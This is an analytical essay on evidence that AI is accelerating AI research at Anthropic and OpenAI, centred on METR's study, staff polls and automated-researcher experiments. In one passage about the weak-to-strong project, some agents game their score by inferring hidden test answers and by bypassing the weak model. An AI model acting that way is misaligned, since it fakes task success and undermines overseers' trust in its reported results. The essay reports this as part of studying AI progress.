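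This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models improve two or three times as fast, because experiments also need compute, and a company doesn't get more chips when its staff write code faster. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of research rises with the productivity gain to the power of 0.55. A gain of 2.8 then gives a speed-up of about 1.8, and the poll's fourfold gain gives 2.1. But in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. If Greenblatt's exponent is about right, that statement and the poll can't both be correct.

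### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic has also measured how often Claude Code succeeds at its tasks. It had Claude read session records and count a success when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in the six months to May 2026. One such session dealt with a routine upgrade that had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

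Users choose which problems to give Claude, which makes the success rate harder to interpret. If they learn which problems Claude can solve and keep the others for themselves, the rate rises even if the model hasn't changed. Trying harder problems when a better model arrives can lower it. A session can also look successful but leave a mistake that no one notices until weeks later. Anthropic warns that changes in workload cause short-term swings in the rate.

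Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also covers work outside coding sessions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal work records to place its R&D on Epoch AI's scale of automation. In February, less than 1% of the work was at level 4, "Leads", which is one level below full autonomy. By August, 26% was at level 4, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

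The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is striking, but an independent rating would make it more convincing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A change in how staff write about their projects, or in the model that reads the records, could move the index even if the work stayed the same.

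OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much it uses AI. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this comparison measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Spending per researcher, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has grown even faster. Between mid-August and October, the daily amount rose from a little over $600 to $2,400 for the median researcher, and from $7,000 to $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Both the hours and the spending include agents' unsuccessful work.

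Some of OpenAI's smaller observations are harder to dismiss. Researchers have been posting fewer requests in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding sessions for troubleshooting experiments because so few people came. Active experimenters also ran more experiments each in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more compute by then.

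The interventions in the table show how much direction OpenAI's agents still needed in the months before the company announced its research intern. A person intervened at least once in most of the longer tasks, even among those that succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a little evidence from the November update about where ideas come from. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In pre-training, some researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

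iXBT also gives a figure for results, which is rarer. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, its frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Over a few months of 2026, meanwhile, the agents' running time per researcher grew elevenfold. So far, an enormous increase in activity has gone with a modest increase in the pace of improvement. Most of that activity is too recent to have affected many of the models in the trend, however, so the index may yet pick up.

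Adding these percentages together or ranking the companies by them would be a mistake. Suppose a researcher spends four days working out why a result looks wrong, and on the fifth asks Claude to write the program that tests her explanation. Claude has written all of that week's code, and the session counts as a success, but Claude has done perhaps a fifth of the work, and she did the most important part. If she gets the explanation from Claude in ten minutes the next week and writes a two-line fix herself, the share of code written by Claude would understate what it did.

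Google has published less than either company, but its leaders say that AI is speeding up its work. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. Neither man gave a figure that anyone could check.

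### Why agents manage shorter tasks at work than on tests

Google released one chart of how often its AI succeeds at internal tasks of different lengths. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses it together with OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real research. The tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The lengths he derives from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

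The 16-minute figure is generous, because Naam raised OpenAI's reported number to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He also finds that task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This finding rests on OpenAI alone, since Google's chart covers a single period.

OpenAI's own November figures allow a rough check. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's type of curve through the middle of the two bands gives these time horizons:

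| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

The 80% values are uncertain because they lie far from the two bands that OpenAI reported. They are consistent with Naam's claim that highly reliable work is confined to short tasks and that the length of those tasks has barely grown. The 50% horizon, however, doubled about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tests but still fast. A working week on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, a smaller gap than Naam finds at 80%. His argument is therefore stronger for work that a company wants to hand over without checking than for work where a failed attempt matters little and somebody can try again.

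Part of the gap comes from the way people use agents. In a passage reposted by Ftrain, Anthropic reported a similar gap in data from Claude Code. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, yet 99.9% of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work were shorter than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned against comparing the two figures directly, because a time horizon measures how long a person would need for a task rather than how long the agent runs, and because in real use Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. Naam's comparison avoids the first problem, since OpenAI also estimates how long a person would need, but it doesn't fully avoid the second. If a researcher steps in early to save time, the task isn't counted as one the agent can finish alone, even if it could have.

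The task times may not be comparable either, because METR's are for a newcomer. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to an expert's times, the possible tenfold difference could account for most of the 18-fold gap at 50% success. As Naam points out, it would still leave much of his gap at 80% unexplained.

The trend is harder to judge than the gap because OpenAI's researchers do not delegate the same tasks every month, and OpenAI warns that this may have affected its success rates. If researchers give agents more ambiguous problems as the models improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the models' ability. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its chart is a better guide to how fast ability is growing, while OpenAI's figures are better evidence of what its researchers can safely leave to an agent today.

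The unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one. The rate was 29% for building environments for training and testing models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

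## METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic

Code counts, success rates and staff polls describe the work that goes into a model, but they don't show whether the finished models are improving faster. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study that tried to measure this from inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

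### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of their models. METR used most of them to analyse the data. METR is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and other AI companies also give it access and tokens when it tests their models.

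thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of the data it received. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for models it had not released, with some sample tasks and answers, and figures on training compute. It also shared records of how efficiently it had trained and run its models over the years, headcounts, surveys of staff by team, counts of merged code, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR interviewed about fifteen key members of staff on a wide range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

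In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. For the newest models, METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded. Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more about measuring how AI accelerates research. Their help must have prevented some misreadings, but it also gave Anthropic a say in how METR understood the data.

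METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it. Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Even this table was difficult to write, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed the redacted information.

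### One score from many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track progress over several years. Today's best models have saturated the tests that GPT-4 found hard, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on many of the tests that are hard now. A capability index gets round this by taking a large table of scores and estimating both how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

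score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores together. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, a model at 140 should score 50%, and a model at 150 should score 88%. The index can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both.

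Epoch AI sets the units by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and every other value follows from those two. When METR reports that the pace of progress has doubled, it means Anthropic's models now gain as many points in one year as they used to gain in two. A model that gains twice as many points isn't necessarily twice as useful, and points may be easier or harder to gain at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

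Anthropic's version, the AECI, applies Epoch AI's approach to the company's own records, including results on internal benchmarks and scores for unreleased models. Epoch AI uses only public scores and those it has measured itself. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. Constant inflation would not affect the measured pace of progress, because it would raise the scores of old and new models alike. But if Anthropic had begun to tune its models more heavily after October 2025, the AECI would show an acceleration that had not happened.

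### Twice the earlier rate

METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
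| METR's overall judgment | around 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The confidence interval covers only the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. Choices such as which models to include and where to divide the two periods affect the result about as much as the noise does. All of METR's choices gave some acceleration, but an acceleration of 1.1 times would be too small to matter.

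According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading and 1.9 is more accurate for Anthropic. At 1.4 times, Anthropic would have made about 17 months of progress in the past year, instead of about 23 months at 1.9 times.

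The main estimate also depends on models that outsiders have never used. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in its report. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Without the internal models, the data look more like a single jump. Anthropic calculated that its best models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, putting it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released afterwards, was only one point above the line, within the margin of error. thezvi thinks it would be valid to argue from the released models alone that Mythos was a one-off and the underlying rate had not changed, but that the internal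 models rule this out. If he is right, the faster pace continued for at least three more models, and a projection should use the steeper line.

If METR's baseline was close to 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's rate of 1.9 times that would be about 26 points a year, well above the 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Each company uses its own set of benchmarks, so the two rates may not be comparable. If they were, Anthropic would have gained almost ten points on OpenAI in a year, about half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. There is no gap of that size between the two companies' released models. Anthropic may have started from behind, its lead may be in unreleased models, or the AECI may be rising faster than Epoch AI's index would for the same models.

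METR's estimate of "around twice" is a judgment by people who also saw the redacted evidence. Most of the project's staff share it, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within the team. METR had reasons to expect a smaller number. Improvements usually get harder to find as a field matures, and AI progress has depended heavily on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. The conclusion is somewhat more persuasive because it went against METR's expectations. Some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier in response.

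### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

An alternative explanation is that Anthropic trained its recent models with more compute. Forecasting AI Futures suggested this for Mythos Preview, citing leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier larger than Opus. If so, the jump might be temporary, and progress would slow again once compute returned to its earlier trend. The blog found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so it could not confirm or rule out this explanation.

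METR had Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains with more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025. If a company's training compute grows fourfold every year, that growth can explain steady progress, but compute would have to start growing even faster to explain a sudden doubling in the pace of progress.

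With compute ruled out, METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but METR found them hard to interpret.

The 80% figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, though it is also easy to misread as AI's share of the research. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI raises that to 2 times, which multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The same calculation gives a multiplier of 1.2 if the true acceleration is 1.3 times, and 2.1 if it is 3 times.

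A multiplier of 1.7 is close to what one would expect from the line counts. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that coding agents multiply productivity by about 2.5, and Greenblatt's rule of thumb converts that to a speed-up of 1.66. The close agreement must be partly luck, since both estimates involve a lot of guesswork, but they start from different data and could easily have differed by a factor of two.

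The timing fits less well, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI now accounts for 80% of it, those other causes must have faded or been small to begin with, while AI's contribution grew. That is possible, because Anthropic's engineers merged more than three times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2025. But better training methods or a larger research staff could also have kept contributing, and METR names such non-AI factors as a reason its estimate might be too high.

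AI contributed mostly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though METR saw some signs that these would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agrees with METR that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Anthropic could therefore be progressing twice as fast as before and still be some way from Clark's milestone of a model that builds its successor without human researchers.

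METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next twelve months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed much of the analysis, so readers cannot tell which potential bottleneck concerned METR most.

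### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, users of the company's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. It was also three times the median answer in the March poll.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not a speed-up for the whole company (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). When it reviewed an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, wording and coarse questions of a survey Anthropic had relied on. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

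The benchmark data give another reason for doubt. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a twelvefold productivity gain should speed up progress about 3.9 times, which is outside the range METR considers plausible for the total acceleration, even before subtracting anything for other causes. Progress 1.7 times as fast would require only about a 2.6-fold productivity gain. Either the rule fails badly for gains as large as twelvefold, perhaps because staff work faster but still have to wait for compute to run experiments, or people at Anthropic overestimate their gains several times over.

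The doubling in staff's answers since Mythos 5 may be more informative than the size of the answers. If staff exaggerate by the same factor every time, a doubling in their answers still reflects a real doubling. But different people may have answered each poll, and people with a better model also take on projects they would not otherwise have attempted, which feel productive but don't bring the next model any closer.

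### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic published several estimates of its speed-up before METR did. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The company was less confident in that assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

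METR could compare the public text with a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but KSL quotes its judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

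Anthropic's public sentence may still have been literally true. It compared the pace of research with AI to the pace without it, while the AECI compares the pace now to the pace before October 2025. If METR is right that the pace has doubled and that 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone was speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7 even in October. But readers couldn't tell from the public sentence how close the company's own estimate was to two.

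Later figures came in system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. According to thezvi, the card for Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models that the cards left out. Because of this difference, and because the 1.5 was a lower bound, the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't show that progress sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

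The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic also published in September, cannot be converted into a speed-up. Claude led 26% of the work by August, but this would have changed the pace of progress little if that work was quick or rarely held anything up. A much smaller share could have made a large difference if it included the slowest step in the process. METR's measurement avoids this problem because it starts from the finished models, although METR then has to infer what made them better.

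### Objections to the study

METR acknowledges the slow baseline in its summary, writing that there are reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). A company that has a weak year and then an ordinary one will appear to accelerate, whether or not AI helped.

Such an effect could come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, almost a year into METR's baseline period. METR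 may therefore be partly comparing older models with reasoning models, which companies developed before AI was much help with research.

However, Anthropic's 13.6 points a year is about the same as Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the whole frontier since late 2024. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's old pace was ordinary for the industry. This is only a rough check, because the line that gives 13.6 runs to February 2026 and so includes some of the period in which METR finds faster growth. The slow baseline is a good reason to take the 1.4 figure seriously, but it would have to be very slow to explain the whole effect.

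The AECI also consists almost entirely of tasks whose answers someone can check, and models improve fastest on such tasks. For this reason, METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and says it is less sure about broader, vaguer work. It also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, more automation of research could add to the pace, and AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact. The study does not measure research judgment directly, so it does not establish that this judgment is improving at twice its old rate.

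The redactions are harder to overcome. METR concedes that its report isn't transparent about the evidence and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He calls this a trade-off and says that Anthropic is still weighing it.

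His argument is plausible for details of training methods, which competitors could copy. It is weaker for some other material, such as how staff in different teams answered a survey, though outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence is like this. Anthropic also benefits commercially from secrecy, so its word that a redaction serves safety is not enough. A second group of reviewers with the same access could check METR's reading without publishing anything confidential. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and adds that Congress should ask for the full report.

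He also takes METR to be hinting that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence. METR's own wording is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers who can see only the public part should probably not assume that the rest would settle the matter either way.

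Finally, Anthropic invited METR to do the study and decided what to share. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public in late November, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. But it had a reason to prefer a lower number too, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down. McCandlish says that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, and METR did use it to criticise the August report. But METR will need Anthropic's goodwill to repeat the measurement. It also has no comparable data from OpenAI or Google, where the pace of progress may not have doubled.

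McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. On the day METR published, he promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks". He said it would also cover new safety and security measures and where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable.

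## Whether AI systems can choose research as well as carry it out

METR's study doesn't show whose ideas made Anthropic's models improve faster. People may still have come up with nearly all of the ideas and tested them sooner because AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. In Anthropic's June essay, Favaro and Clark raise the objection that if choosing the right problems is what drives progress, automating everything else produces a very capable assistant but not a system that could design its successor.

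An AI without research judgment could still achieve something, because even a system that picked experiments at random would occasionally find an improvement. The objection must therefore be that such an AI would waste so much time and compute on bad experiments that progress would be much slower than with people choosing, or would stop. The strength of this objection depends on how much worse AI's choices are than people's, and on how much time and compute a bad choice wastes.

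Favaro and Clark reply that most AI progress is incremental and that AI can do incremental work. Clark also relies on the first premise in his newsletter. If both are true, AI can make progress without the rare original ideas that change the field. Their examples of such ideas are the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, and mixture-of-experts, which saves computation by passing each piece of text through only a few of the model's many parts.

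If AI never learns to choose research well, they still expect laboratories to work much faster, but with people choosing the projects. That would fall short of full recursive self-improvement. They also suggest, more ambitiously, that research judgment is one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

### Whether progress needs rare ideas

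The Transformer and mixture-of-experts arrived years apart, whereas companies now release new frontier models every few months. Most successors therefore did not need a new idea as important as those two, because their developers could reuse existing ones. An AI system designing the next model could do the same.

But the rarity of such ideas is weak evidence of how much progress depends on them. Neither the June essay nor Clark's newsletter estimates what share of past gains came from these two. Years of incremental work have gone into scaling and refining the Transformer, and the same effort might have achieved much less with an older design. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which progress stalls until somebody finds a replacement for the Transformer. The two examples are therefore stronger evidence against a long series of successors than against a single one. An AI that never had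 an idea of this kind might still build the next model and the one after that, with smaller gains each time.

A bigger gap in the reply is that incremental work also takes judgment. When a large training run goes wrong, somebody has to decide whether to suspect the data, the hardware or the method, and which small experiment would identify the cause. Clark accepts that intuition helps researchers decide which settings to vary, but thinks AI can take over this choice as well. His example is neural architecture search, an early technique in which a program tried many network designs. This works well when each trial takes little compute and produces a numerical score. In spring 2026, Clark did not think AI could invent radical new ideas, so his argument depends on AI making good choices in ordinary research.

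### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research, using records of its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. In each session, the researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

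Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so the 51% doesn't show that Opus 4.5 had caught up with them. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Researchers go astray at some decisions and make strong moves at others, so the overall result depends on the mix. If a model's suggestion is better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time when the researcher goes astray and 20% of the time otherwise, it is better at half of all decisions only if the researcher goes astray at about 68% of them. If the researcher goes astray at one decision in ten, the model's suggestion is better about 24% of the time. This calculation is rough because many decisions are probably neither detours nor especially strong moves. When the researcher's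 move was strong, the model's suggestion may also have been equally good without counting as better.

The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments. With a sample of 129, each percentage is uncertain by eight or nine points either way, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than 13 points. The low score on the second set makes it less likely that the judge just preferred Claude's suggestions. But Anthropic gave one approximate figure for all the models on that set, so it's unclear whether newer models are catching up with researchers' good decisions or only getting better at avoiding their bad ones. The test also covers only small choices within a project that somebody had already decided to pursue.

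### Research that comes with a score

The April project on weaker models supervising stronger ones gave Claude more freedom. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the answers of a weak one, which makes mistakes. Their score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

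The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier research and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents were free to invent new methods, and they worked for 800 hours in total, against about 112 for two people working eight hours a day. The comparison shows that agents can make fast, cheap progress on such a problem, but it's a poor test of whether their ideas are better than a researcher's.

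People had also made some of the most important choices. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective measure of success. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less than 97% of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the two researchers.

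In another trial, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The agents then did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. They did better when they could run a small experiment, look at the result and change course. Claude was apparently not very good at telling which ideas would work and made up for it by testing many of them.

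Wen and colleagues write that if the only measure of good taste in research is the final result, it's debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". Varied ideas were evidently enough on their problem, since each training run took less than two hours. A company can't try hundreds of ideas at full scale, so it needs results from small experiments to carry over to large ones.

The agents' methods did not work reliably in new settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. This is weak evidence that agents' ideas can't transfer, because the team tested only one method at that scale and suspects that its simple set-up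 caused the failure. But the 97% result does not show what the agents could do for a frontier model.

Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer without using the weak model. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Knowing which results to trust is part of research judgment, and people supplied that judgment in this project.

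### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to retrain a small model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems.

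The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents pulled ahead after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would score well by luck alone. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. It provides little evidence about whether an agent's first idea is better than a researcher's.

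The August study also compared thirty runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas with thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, although directions from people had helped a lot in April. Opus 4.8 may be better at choosing directions than Opus 4.6 was, or the survey of earlier research that every agent read in August may have provided the variety that people had provided in April.

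The agents didn't need a researcher to give them an idea, but they relied heavily on that earlier research, which people had done. Of the methods they proposed against sycophancy, 98% built on the same published approach. In a single trial without the survey, they closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% when they had it.

One experiment came closer to having a model build its successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8. This version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 but had not yet had most of its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

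So an AI system has already done something close to one real step in producing a stronger model. However, Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not propose new training methods. It was also optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%. That audit covers only ten kinds of failure, so the released model may be better behaved in ways the audit missed.

### Research without a score

In all these projects, the agents had a numerical score that showed whether an idea had worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a research question without such a score. They took the central questions from two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those submissions then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

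For each of two research questions, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for its experiments. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

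The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Neither the agents' engineering nor their first hypotheses were the problem. The agents repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help, and the authors found the first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first attempts.

The agents went wrong in how they responded to results. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The agent working on the alarm tried and rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours. Then, with about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it was looking for couldn't exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this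 inference "a huge leap".

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which warned them about many of the faults that the human graders later found. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second attempt at the alarm question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, although that model found more realistic data and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

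Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The study's core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The study also had no human comparison under the same conditions. The original authors had worked for months, so a good researcher with only six days might have been rejected too. But such a researcher would probably not have declared the problem insoluble with most of the six days left, which makes that failure more telling than the rejection. Requiring the agents to hand in a paper, with no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing, may have encouraged it.

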